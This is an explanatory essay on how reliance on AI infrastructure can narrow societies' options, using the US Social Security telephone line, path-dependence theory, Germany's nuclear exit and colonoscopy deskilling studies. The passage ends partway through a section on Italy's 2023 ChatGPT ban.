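# How dependence on AI infrastructure could limit what societies can choose

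## What it means for a society to depend on AI

AI infrastructure is the equipment and services that deliver AI to users: chips, the data centres that house them, electricity, cloud services that rent out computing power, AI models, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and can act through software, payments or messages. Companies, banks and public agencies use it for part of their daily work. A society depends on this infrastructure when losing it would do serious harm because no adequate substitute is available. The concern is political as well as economic, because voters and parliaments can keep every formal right to restrict AI or manage without it and still lose the practical ability to use those rights. The most extreme form of this concern is the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over economies, cultures and states step by step as AI replaces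 their participation. Much reliance on AI is far less serious, because it makes the alternatives more expensive without removing them.

### The Social Security telephone line

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to about 74 million people, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. In August 2024 the agency moved its national telephone number to a new cloud platform supplied by Amazon Web Services, and it has since introduced a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025, according to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General. The 2025 figure is probably too high, because until April of that year the agency counted automated responses rather than calls. A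 table the agency sent to the Senate in 2026 suggests slower growth. From October 2025 to April 2026, self-service handled 13.2 million callers to the national number, about twice as many as in the same months two years earlier, while employees handled 22.9 million.

The average wait for callers to reach a person fell from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024 to 0.6 minutes in July 2026, the Social Security Administration (2026) reported. The auditors found that this measure counts anyone who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes, although callbacks took about an hour on average in September 2025. Software was also not the only reason waits fell. The staff available for the line shrank from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 between October 2024 and June 2025. In July 2025 the agency began lending about 1,000 field-office workers a day to the phones, and the average wait dropped that month from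 13.3 to 7.5 minutes. By June 2026 it had reassigned over 2,000 employees, according to *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026), a news report on a congressional hearing.

The agency could still send every call back to a person, but if all the self-service callers wanted one, employees would have to take about 58 percent more calls than they do now. The agency has also lost many of the people who knew the work. *Senate Democrats push Social Security on employee reassignments to phone line* (2026) reports that 1,387 contact representatives left in 2025. At the June hearing, Representative Don Beyer said that temporary phone staff used to get months of training and now reportedly get three hours. The employees' union, AFGE Council 220, has asked Congress for $3 billion to hire 3,000 to 5,000 permanent telephone representatives and up to 20,000 field-office workers and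 support staff. This request covers far more than replacing a chatbot, and it equals about two-fifths of the nearly $7.7 billion that the agency was seeking for a year's payroll, according to KFF Health News. Even if Congress voted the money, it could not do much to shorten the months of recruitment and training.

### The layers and who supplies them

A chatbot depends on a long supply chain. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide it into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large general models on which other firms build products) and applications. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes how the physical parts connect. Chip makers rely on specialised suppliers of materials and equipment. Data-centre operators install the finished chips in racks of servers, which need electricity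 and fast networks. Developers who train and run models then buy access to this computing power from cloud providers.

Most of the largest cloud companies rely on one chip designer, Nvidia. The exception is Google, which holds around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022. About three quarters of that runs on chips Google designed, according to *Who owns the world's compute?* by the research group Epoch AI. Ownership of the chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 percent of what businesses worldwide spent on ordinary cloud services in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*.

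Competition among models is much stronger. A model typically stays among the best for its price for only a few months, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), although the United States and China produce nearly all the leading ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone serves around one billion people. But OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A customer who switches developers may therefore still depend on the same cloud company's data centres.

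### Use and three kinds of dependence

To tell whether people depend on an AI service, one has to ask what would happen if they lost it. The number of users doesn't show this, because even if a service has a billion users, many of them would be annoyed to lose it but would go back to a search engine or a colleague. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) offers a workable test taken from earlier studies of infrastructure. A system becomes infrastructure when others organise their practices around it, when taking part in an activity requires access to it, and when they could not replace it without significant disruption. Herrera's article is conceptual and does not measure these conditions, but an investigator can check each one in a given office or firm.

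Supplier dependence is reliance on one provider, and it ends if another can take over. *SSA Abandoned $160 Million+ Next Generation Telephony Project* (2025), a report by the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General, describes one case. In November 2023 the agency finished moving its national phone number to a Verizon system, under a contract signed in 2020. Waits and dropped calls increased, and the contract had too few quality standards for the agency to hold Verizon to account. After ten months the agency moved the line to another platform while continuing to take calls. The exit was expensive, as the agency had paid Verizon over $160 million by March 2025.

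*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that companies are less locked in to AI providers than to makers of business software such as SAP or Oracle, because several AI providers offer comparable capabilities and a company can move its own code from one to another. This argument is plausible for models but weaker further down the supply chain, where five companies own most of the capacity.

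Technology dependence is reliance on AI, whoever provides it. If Social Security moved its chatbot from Amazon to a competitor, it would still need a chatbot. Competition policy does little to reduce this dependence and may well deepen it, since cheap tools from many suppliers give organisations more reason to build their work around AI.

Investment dependence is the reliance of economic growth, savings, lenders or public budgets on continued spending on AI, and it can affect people who never use AI. Herrera describes the loop behind it, in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capable models possible, and the hope that those models will raise productivity brings in more finance. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If such spending stopped, builders, chip makers and lenders would take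 losses even if every existing model kept working.

### Legally open and usable

An option is legally open when no rule forbids it. It is usable only if decision-makers can also carry it out in time and bear everything they would lose by leaving their current arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of extreme risks. They argue that delegating work to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

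A society can still choose an option that has become more expensive. In fiscal 2024, for example, the country paid for people to answer most of Social Security's calls. Leaving AI stops being a usable option when the loss would be more than the deciders could absorb, or when leaving would take longer than the time they have. If people stay with AI for either reason although they would now prefer something else, economists call the result lock-in. Counting only the losses and work of leaving also omits the gains, such as better answers to unusual questions. A government that could leave but stays because leaving would be a bad bargain has still made a choice.

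The exit cost *X* has three parts:

$$X = S + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{L_t}{(1+r)^t} + \sum_{t=T+1}^{H} \frac{D_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here *S* is the one-off cost of switching, such as recruitment, training and new equipment. *L* is the loss in each year of the transition, which lasts *T* years. *D* is the lasting shortfall, the amount by which the alternative does worse than AI in each later year, up to a horizon of *H* years. The discount rate *r* gives later losses less weight. Since *D* compares the alternative with the AI of the same year, better AI raises the exit cost even if the alternative works as well as before. Some losses, such as a disabled person's month without income, are hard to express in money, and an honest assessor lists them beside *X*.

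A hypothetical regional benefits office decides 50,000 claims a month with AI and has enough caseworkers left to decide 10,000 by hand. Recruiting and training enough caseworkers for the rest would take two years. After that, the office would cost €8 million a year more to run than it did with AI. The regional parliament could bear an exit cost of up to €150 million over ten years, discounting future costs at 4 percent a year.

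If the office has two years' notice that it will lose the AI, it trains new staff while the AI keeps deciding claims. If it loses the AI overnight, it has nobody to decide four in five claims. It then hires temporary staff at emergency rates and sends out advances, some to people who aren't entitled to them, while other claimants fall behind on their rent.

| Invented figures, € million | Two years' notice | Overnight |
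|---|---|---|
| One-off cost of switching (*S*) | 30.0 | 45.0 |
| Transition loss in year 1, undiscounted | 5.0 | 120.0 |
| Transition loss in year 2, undiscounted | 5.0 | 40.0 |
| Both transition losses, discounted | 9.4 | 152.4 |
| Lasting shortfall in years 3 to 10, discounted | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| Exit cost (*X*) | 89.2 | 247.2 |
| Most that the parliament could bear | 150.0 | 150.0 |

The law, the alternative and the lasting shortfall are the same in both columns. Notice saves €158 million, nearly all of it during the transition. More money might not make an overnight exit workable. If claimants must be paid within the month, the exit would take too long however much parliament spent.

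### An order of assessment

Claims that an institution "cannot do without AI" are easier to check in a fixed order, starting by naming the function. "Social Security" is too broad because it covers several functions, each with its own substitute. One is answering standard questions by phone. Another is deciding applications for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The Social Security Administration (2026) has processed over 340,000 of those applications automatically from start to finish.

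Without the chatbot, some callers could use the telephone line's plain automated menus instead of speaking to an employee, for example to verify a benefit or order a replacement card. The agency's self-service totals combine the menus and the chatbot, so the extra 58 percent of calls is closer to an upper limit on what employees would face without the chatbot than to a forecast.

Once the function and its alternative are specified, it is possible to estimate what an exit would require for a given period of notice. The remaining question is who decides and who bears the burden, and in this case they are different people. The commissioner decides how the phone line works and Congress decides the budget. Callers bear the waits, and visitors to field offices may get worse service when staff are lent to the phones. The auditors did not examine whether that lending had harmed the field offices.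 Management said it had found no major problems, while the union said staff shortages had forced some offices to close temporarily. An exit can look manageable to the people deciding on it because others bear the burden. A country may also have enough resources for an exit even if the agency that would have to carry it out does not.

### Three decisions that people often confuse

"Stopping AI" can mean several things, and some would be much harder on a society than others. A society that stops using AI gives up systems it already relies on, so it bears the full consequences of its dependence.

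Stopping the development of stronger AI would leave existing systems running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. A halt to development would affect the research and training half. Social Security's chatbot, for example, would still answer the same 74 questions. Users would forgo later improvements, and the immediate losses would fall mainly on those who had invested in growth. Evidence that a hospital could not manage a week without AI is therefore a strong argument against withdrawing AI abruptly, but a weak one against pausing the training of more powerful models. Similarly, a government that can enforce such a pause may still be unable to run its own offices without AI.

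A government can also keep AI but change the terms on which it is used, by taxing it, requiring audits, insisting on a second supplier or guaranteeing access to a human being. John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called the agency with an unusual question about his son's benefits. He told KFF Health News that the chatbot repeated stock answers and did not respond to his key presses until it malfunctioned and put him through to an agent. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, said her team had worked on such a bot and had wanted more time to make its answers accurate. A key that always connects callers to a person would have met McGing's complaint. It would require some additional staff time, and the chatbot could keep answering everyone else.

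## How reliance on a technology becomes hard to reverse

A technology can become harder to give up over the years without anyone deciding that it should. An office that has just bought an AI system still has its old staff and procedures, so it can go back within weeks. Ten years later, going back may take a recruitment drive and a new training college. By then, the system has become more valuable because others use it too, and the office has bought equipment that works with nothing else. Its staff have forgotten the old method, and rivals would overtake it if it stopped using the system.

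### Returns that rise with adoption

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur explains how small accidents can settle which technology everyone uses. He starts with an island where cars arrive before there is any rule of the road. Drivers don't care which side they use as long as others use it too. One side gets ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and soon everyone drives there. Paying a few drivers to change sides would then be useless. When Sweden switched from left to right in 1967, it made everyone change on the same September morning.

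In the model itself, people arrive one at a time, choose technology A or B, and keep it. R-types start out preferring A and S-types start out preferring B. Both technologies improve with use, so what each person gets depends on how many have already chosen A (*n*<sub>A</sub>) and B (*n*<sub>B</sub>):

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-type | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

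The first term in each cell is the payoff if nobody has adopted the technology yet, with $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$. The numbers *r* and *s* give the value that each earlier adoption adds. An S-type deserts B once A's lead is large enough:

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

R-types likewise desert A once B leads by more than $(a_R - b_R)/r$. Beyond either point everyone chooses the leader, so the lead can only grow. If both types are equally common and arrive in random order, one technology is certain to take the whole market in the long run. Someone who knows every payoff but not the order of arrival still can't say which one. The most they can work out is the odds. Leaving aside the rounding to whole adopters, A's chance of winning is

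$$\frac{s\,(a_R - b_R)}{s\,(a_R - b_R) + r\,(b_S - a_S)}$$

A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Each person values their favourite technology at 10 and the other at 7, and every earlier adoption of a technology adds 2 to its value. Once a technology leads by two adoptions, even people who prefer the other one choose it. Five R-types and five S-types queue to choose. The example has two versions, which differ only in that the third and fourth people in the queue swap places with the fifth and sixth.

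| Place | First queue | A / B | Choice | Second queue | A / B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 / 7 | A | R | 10 / 7 | A |
| 2 | S | 9 / 10 | B | S | 9 / 10 | B |
| 3 | R | 12 / 9 | A | S | 9 / 12 | B |
| 4 | R | 14 / 9 | A | S | 9 / 14 | B |
| 5 | S | 13 / 12 | A | R | 12 / 13 | B |
| 6 | S | 15 / 12 | A | R | 12 / 15 | B |
| 7 | S | 17 / 12 | A | S | 9 / 20 | B |
| 8 to 10 | R, S, R | A higher | A | R, S, R | B higher | B |

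Nine of the ten people end up with A in the first queue and nine with B in the second. The subsidy needed to change someone's choice also depends on timing. In the first queue, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would have persuaded the fifth person to choose B, but an eleventh person, if also an S-type, would need more than 13. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, gives this as the reason ordinary taxes and subsidies do little once a technology has won. It adds that the tendency toward lock-in can become stronger when people base their choices on what they expect later adopters to do.

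Suppose benefit offices can decide claims with either an AI system or trained caseworkers. Each office that adopts the AI gives software firms a reason to improve it and consultants a reason to learn it. Employing caseworkers also has increasing returns, because a college will only run a course for them if enough offices are hiring. If too many offices switch to the AI and the course closes, even offices that prefer caseworkers will find them harder to recruit.

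Arthur notes, however, that two technologies can share a market if further use stops improving them, or if users' circumstances differ. Cotton manufacturers used two kinds of spinning machine side by side until the 1920s, because one was more efficient and the other could handle more grades of cotton. AI and human caseworkers could similarly coexist if people remained better at unusual claims.

### Investments that fit only one system

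A machine that is already paid for can keep an inferior method in use, but only until the machine wears out. Data-centre operators replace their chips every few years, so if this were the only obstacle, reliance on AI should be fairly easy to reverse. But an arrangement can outlive all its equipment, as it has on the railways. *Path dependence*, Puffert's survey of the economic research, traces the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches between the rails to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with that gauge and kept using it. None of the early equipment survives, yet over half of the world's railways still use the same gauge, because track and wheels have to fit each other and railways almost never replace both at once.

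The economist Paul David called this technical interrelatedness. He listed it as one of three conditions under which an early choice persists, along with increasing returns and investments that are costly to reverse, including investments in people's skills. Switching later can be too expensive to carry out. Spain's different railway gauge, for example, has become more of a burden as its economy has joined the rest of Europe's, but an estimated cost of $5 billion has ruled out conversion, according to Puffert.

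A company that builds its work around AI agents gets into a similar position. The agents read its files, fill in its forms and deal with its suppliers' software. When the company replaces its accounting system, it buys one that the agents can use, and when it replaces the agents, it buys ones that can use the accounting system. No single purchase commits the company to AI, but the parts never all come up for renewal in the same year. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly expects that early decisions about training data or about releasing a model's parameters would leave traces in later AI systems. This forecast is based on analogy, and AI is too new for anyone to have confirmed it.

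### Skills and equipment that disappear

Few organisations keep paying for an old method long after they have stopped using it. The staff retire or move to other jobs, someone sells the equipment, and the last people who knew the exceptions to the rules take that knowledge with them. In the equation for exit cost, these losses raise the one-off cost of switching and lengthen the transition. They can also increase the lasting shortfall if the new staff never become as good as the old. To measure how quickly people lose skills by using AI, researchers can take the AI away.

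In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich described how a whole society can become dependent on a technology. An ordinary monopoly limits people to one brand. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink in Nicaragua, a thirsty person could still drink water. In what Illich called a radical monopoly, one type of product takes over how a need is met and excludes what people could do for themselves. Cars had done this in Los Angeles by spreading the city out until it was practically impossible to get around on foot or by bicycle, no matter how many carmakers competed. In the previous section's terms, Coca-Cola's customers would have a supplier dependence, while Los Angeles had a technology dependence.

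Illich's account of funerals in Mexico shows the stages more clearly. A generation earlier, families had looked after their own dead, apart from the grave-digger's work and the priest's blessing. The first funeral homes had trouble finding customers because people in the cities still knew what to do. In the 1960s they gained control of new cemeteries and sold packages that included the casket and the service. Legislators then began to require families to use an undertaker. It became harder for families to keep their skills because they had less practice and fewer places where they could use what they knew.

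Illich also explained why people rarely vote such an arrangement out. Many more people oppose cars in general than object to driving their own, because each driver considers the harm done by one car insignificant. When a government breaks up an ordinary monopoly, the loss falls on the few who profited from it. The public already bears the burden of a radical monopoly, and would have to decide that ending it is less of a burden than keeping it.

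Illich tended to underrate what people gained from industrial products. A family may be glad to hire an undertaker, for example. The same book predicts that feeding the hungry through modern farming would increase starvation by 1985, but world food production grew faster than population. The idea of radical monopoly is still useful without Illich's dislike of industry, because it draws attention to whether the alternative survives after most people stop using it. By that standard, an AI system that answers routine letters is much less of a risk if clerks still answer some themselves than if it replaces them.

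### Competition that punishes whoever abstains

Sometimes an organisation keeps the staff and skills to go back to an older technology but still can't, because others have moved on. Puffert gives an example from farming, where some farmers control pests partly with predatory insects instead of relying on chemicals. Pesticide drifting over from neighbouring fields often makes this impossible, so the method works only if all the farms in an area use it. A farmer surrounded by farms that spray can't use it, even with the knowledge and legal right to do so.

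Speed has a similar effect. In the early years of computing, the engineer J. W. Forrester told the US Navy in a memorandum that human organisations could not pass on information fast enough for modern air warfare, whatever the advantages of human judgement. Once one side had faster aircraft, the other could no longer decide slowly without unacceptable losses.

In cybersecurity, organisations can come to need AI because attackers use it. When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, then exploit it wherever the repair has not been installed. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers need 30 days to do this and a hospital's technicians take 20 days to test and install the repair. The hospital is protected ten days before an attack is ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 18 days, even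 though its technicians work as well as before. To shorten that period, it has to use AI or do less testing.

A law could remove the competitive pressure on businesses to use AI. If all banks were barred from using it to approve loans, none would lose customers by going without it. But a law would not remove the pressure that comes from attackers, because they would not obey it. Defenders could connect fewer machines to the internet or run less software so that they had less to patch. That would take years of rebuilding, and a hospital would still have to install this week's patches in the meantime.

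Hasty patching can also cause failures. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, the US government's electronic intelligence service. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage. But the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The week therefore provides one officially acknowledged case of rushed patching causing a failure, but no evidence of a general breakdown caused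 by AI.

### Alternatives that nobody tried

Forrester assumed that the Navy had to keep making the same decisions centrally. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, questioned this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The armed forces could have given up some of these decisions or passed them to smaller units closer to events. Computers allowed them to keep their central planning instead. Weizenbaum accepted that the computer had arrived "just in time", but thought it had saved institutions that might otherwise have had to change.

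Weizenbaum's more specific evidence comes from business, where managers who had decided to buy a computer often ordered a thorough study of their operations to find out what it should do. Academic Loitering's *Computer power conserves power* (2021), a blog post on his book, quotes his observation that these studies often revealed ways to improve the work, sometimes radically, without any computer. Many firms bought one anyway, for reasons such as fashion or prestige. They then organised themselves around it, and after some years they really could not manage without it. Weizenbaum concluded that society had not needed computers to survive the post-war years, but came to need them once they had helped to reshape it.

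Even when a society cannot do without a technology today, that is a weak argument for the original decision to adopt it. In one small example of an alternative to new technology, Social Security shortened waits by lending field-office staff to its telephone line. An agency that had only compared one chatbot with another would have missed that option. Weizenbaum (1972) argued in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* that people had let technology determine which questions they asked. An ordinary person hearing of large data banks might ask "Do we need these things?", while technologists ask how to make them safe.

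The Technium's *The Machine That Made Us*, a blog post written after Weizenbaum's death, replaces the word "computer" with "printing" in one of Weizenbaum's passages, which reads just as well with the change. Printing also became indispensable and hard to undo, and the post argues that people are better off for it. This is a good argument against treating dependence as harmful in itself, but it does not answer Weizenbaum's point that managers skipped a comparison they could have made. Readers have also had centuries to find out whether they liked the results of printing.

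In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked why technology so often seems out of control even though people make every decision about it. Part of his answer was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. A benefits agency might introduce software to help callers and end up judging itself by how many calls the software completes. It would then have no reason to look for an alternative, because by its own measure nothing would be wrong. Winner suggested deliberately unplugging some systems to learn what people had come to rely on.

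In *Technological Momentum* (1994), the historian Thomas P. Hughes argued that society shapes a technical system most easily while the system is young. Once the system has factories, trained specialists and investors, it increasingly shapes society. Hughes had earlier studied German chemists who built up plants and expertise in high-pressure chemistry to make ammonia. When demand fell after the First World War, they looked for other uses for both, and turned to methanol and then synthetic petrol. AI companies with large data centres and thousands of engineers have the same reason to find new uses for them, and also have the means to influence policy.

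Pressure on many parts of a system at once can break what Hughes calls its momentum. After 1970, American carmakers turned to smaller, cleaner cars under combined pressure from fuel prices, regulators and customers. Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out organised resistance, such as the Luddites' breaking of textile machines in 1811 and 1812 and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on AI. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance is likely to be most effective while the resisters' labour is still needed.

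### What would count as lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute that lock-in is common, and theirs is the most important objection in this literature. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three degrees of path dependence, meaning outcomes that depend on earlier choices. In the first, an old choice persists and does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known at the time, or changing it would cost more than it is worth. Only the third involves a remediable loss, where people know of a better option that is worth its full cost and still fail to take it.

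Liebowitz and Margolis think the third degree of path dependence is rare because somebody could usually make money by ending it. In Arthur's second example, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B only 4, but B improves faster. After more than thirty adoptions of each, B would be worth more than A, and after ninety it would be worth 31 against A's 19. Each newcomer still picks A because nobody has started using B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could attract the first users with a low price and recover the money later.

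The historical record gives considerable support to those who doubt that markets lock in inferior technologies. The best-known supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which David described as inferior to a layout that August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments behind the more dramatic claims for Dvorak's layout were unreliable, and they cite studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimated about 10 percent. Even so, Puffert accepts that retraining typists would cost more than it would gain. In a later survey, *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior choices had no empirical support in private markets, but that less was known outside markets, where benefits agencies and parliaments operate.

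Britain's small coal wagons are perhaps the strongest evidence against them. The historian Peter Scott found, as Puffert reports, that larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent on the investment. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulations obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings would only come once most of the old wagons were gone. Britain replaced them after it nationalised coal and the railways in the 1940s. It is unclear whether this case meets the test, because Scott did not calculate whether the benefits would have covered the cost of changing the ownership rules earlier.

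Applying the test to AI requires evidence that a specific alternative exists, that the people deciding know about it, that its benefits exceed all the costs of switching, and that they stay with AI anyway. The hypothetical benefits office from the previous section could leave AI at an exit cost of €89.2 million if it had two years' notice. If returning to caseworkers avoided wrong decisions and appeals worth €120 million over the same ten years, and negotiating the change with unions and other agencies cost €10 million, leaving would bring a net gain of €20.8 million. A parliament that knew this and did nothing would be in the third degree. If the avoided errors were worth only €60 million, staying would be the better choice, even if everyone regretted the original purchase. An overnight exit would fail the test in both cases because it would cost €247.2 million.

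The market remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe works better for dependence on a particular AI company than for dependence on AI to do caseworkers' jobs. A company with a superior model can offer it cheaply to win customers from a rival. But nobody owns the general supply of trained caseworkers, so no investor can profit by paying for their training now and charging for it later. If anyone maintains that supply, it will probably have to be a government or a professional body.

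Liebowitz and Margolis's test also measures waste, and a society can lose an option without wasting anything. If AI gets better every year while the human alternative stays the same, staying with AI may be efficient at every step and so pass their test, even though after twenty years leaving may cost more than the country could bear. Voters who then wanted to leave for reasons other than efficiency, such as wanting a person to judge their case, would be unable to. The objection therefore refutes many claims that markets have chosen the wrong technology, but it doesn't settle whether people can still reverse the choice.

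### How Germany gave up nuclear power

Countries do sometimes abandon a technology they rely on. In 2010 nuclear power supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut eight of the country's 17 reactors and set dates for closing the rest. The last three stopped on 15 April 2023, about twelve years later. Preparations had begun well before the accident. An earlier government agreed on a phase-out with the operators in 2000, and a later one postponed it.

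Germany agreed to pay its nuclear operators about €2.4 billion in compensation. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant data to estimate the effects of the first closures. Coal-fired plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and they estimated the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They doubted that the lower risk of a nuclear accident justified this cost.

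On those figures, Germany's nuclear exit did more harm than good, but the country could carry it out because it already had coal and gas plants and power lines to its neighbours. Consumers could use electricity from any of these sources without changing their appliances. The long timetable also gave companies time to build wind and solar farms. A country that wanted to withdraw AI from its benefits offices would likewise need a substitute, in this case caseworkers, and would have to start training them before it switched anything off.

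## Measuring reliance by taking AI away

Before Germany closed its reactors, grid operators could measure how much electricity each one supplied. Reliance on AI is harder to measure. Managers of an office that has used AI for some years can see how much work gets done with it, but they can only guess how much the same staff would do without it. To find out, they can take the AI away for a while and measure the work. Researchers have done this in hospitals, and a government ban and a series of technical failures have also let them observe people working without AI.

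### Three measurements

The withdrawal test compares one measure of output at three times: before anyone adopted AI ($V_0$), while people work with it ($V_1$) and after its removal ($W$). The benefit of AI is $V_1 - V_0$, and the ability that people have lost since adoption is $V_0 - W$. Together they make up the drop in output when the AI goes:

$$V_1 - W = (V_1 - V_0) + (V_0 - W)$$

Suppose each caseworker in the hypothetical benefits office decided 20 claims a day before AI, decides 50 with it, and decides 16 when it is switched off. Of the 34 claims lost each day, 30 are the gain from AI and 4 reflect a decline in the caseworker's own ability. The office could recover the 4 with practice, but it would need more caseworkers to replace the 30. In the exit-cost equation, the drop raises the transition loss *L*, and any part the office never recovers counts toward the lasting shortfall *D*.

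An office that never recorded $V_0$ can still measure the total drop, but can't divide it into these two parts. The test also assumes that nothing else changed between the measurements, which is rarely true in a working hospital.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software helps by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

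*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. In the three months before, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, the software ran only on some days, and on the days without it the same doctors found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations, or 22.4 percent. This drop of 6.0 percentage points is an estimate of the ability they lost, though the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

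With the software on, the rate was 25.3 percent, which was also lower than before AI was introduced, by 3.1 points on the raw figures. A hospital that only compared days with and without AI would have missed this fall and credited the software with a gain of 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials overstated the value of AI in this way, because the doctors in them had already got used to it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, replies that one would have to check whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had used it before.

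The fall on AI days is also a reason to doubt that lost skill explains everything, since something else may have lowered both rates. One candidate is workload. After Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors find less when they hurry, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients also differed somewhat before and after, although the decline remained after adjustment for their age and sex. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those centres' earlier rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats the result as a signal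 from a single before-and-after study, not an established effect.

The Polish doctors never lost their AI, because they kept using it on other days. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which the AI was taken away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

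| Percent of examinations | $V_0$ | $V_1$ | $W$ | Benefit ($V_1 - V_0$) | Lost ability ($V_0 - W$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | −3.1 | 6.0 |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 7.6 | −4.4 |

In Norway, the only statistically significant change was that the less experienced doctors did better while they used AI. They also seemed to do better after they stopped using it than before they started, but that improvement almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between their patients. On average, about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and the doctors would have learned something in that time anyway.

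Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once the AI is gone. An earlier eye-tracking experiment that both teams cite fits this idea, because doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when software was helping. If they are right, the Polish doctors had relaxed their attention without losing their skill, and a hospital that lost its AI would recover quickly. But the Norwegian trial was too small to settle this. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations each after the AI was gone.

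### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and its maker OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. ChatGPT was four months old. Two research teams used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code that puts a time on every change. Both compared Italians with programmers in countries that had no ban, a method called difference-in-differences:

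$$\text{effect} = (\text{Italy after} - \text{Italy before}) - (\text{others after} - \text{others before})$$

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. It gives the right answer only if Italian activity would otherwise have moved in parallel with activity elsewhere.

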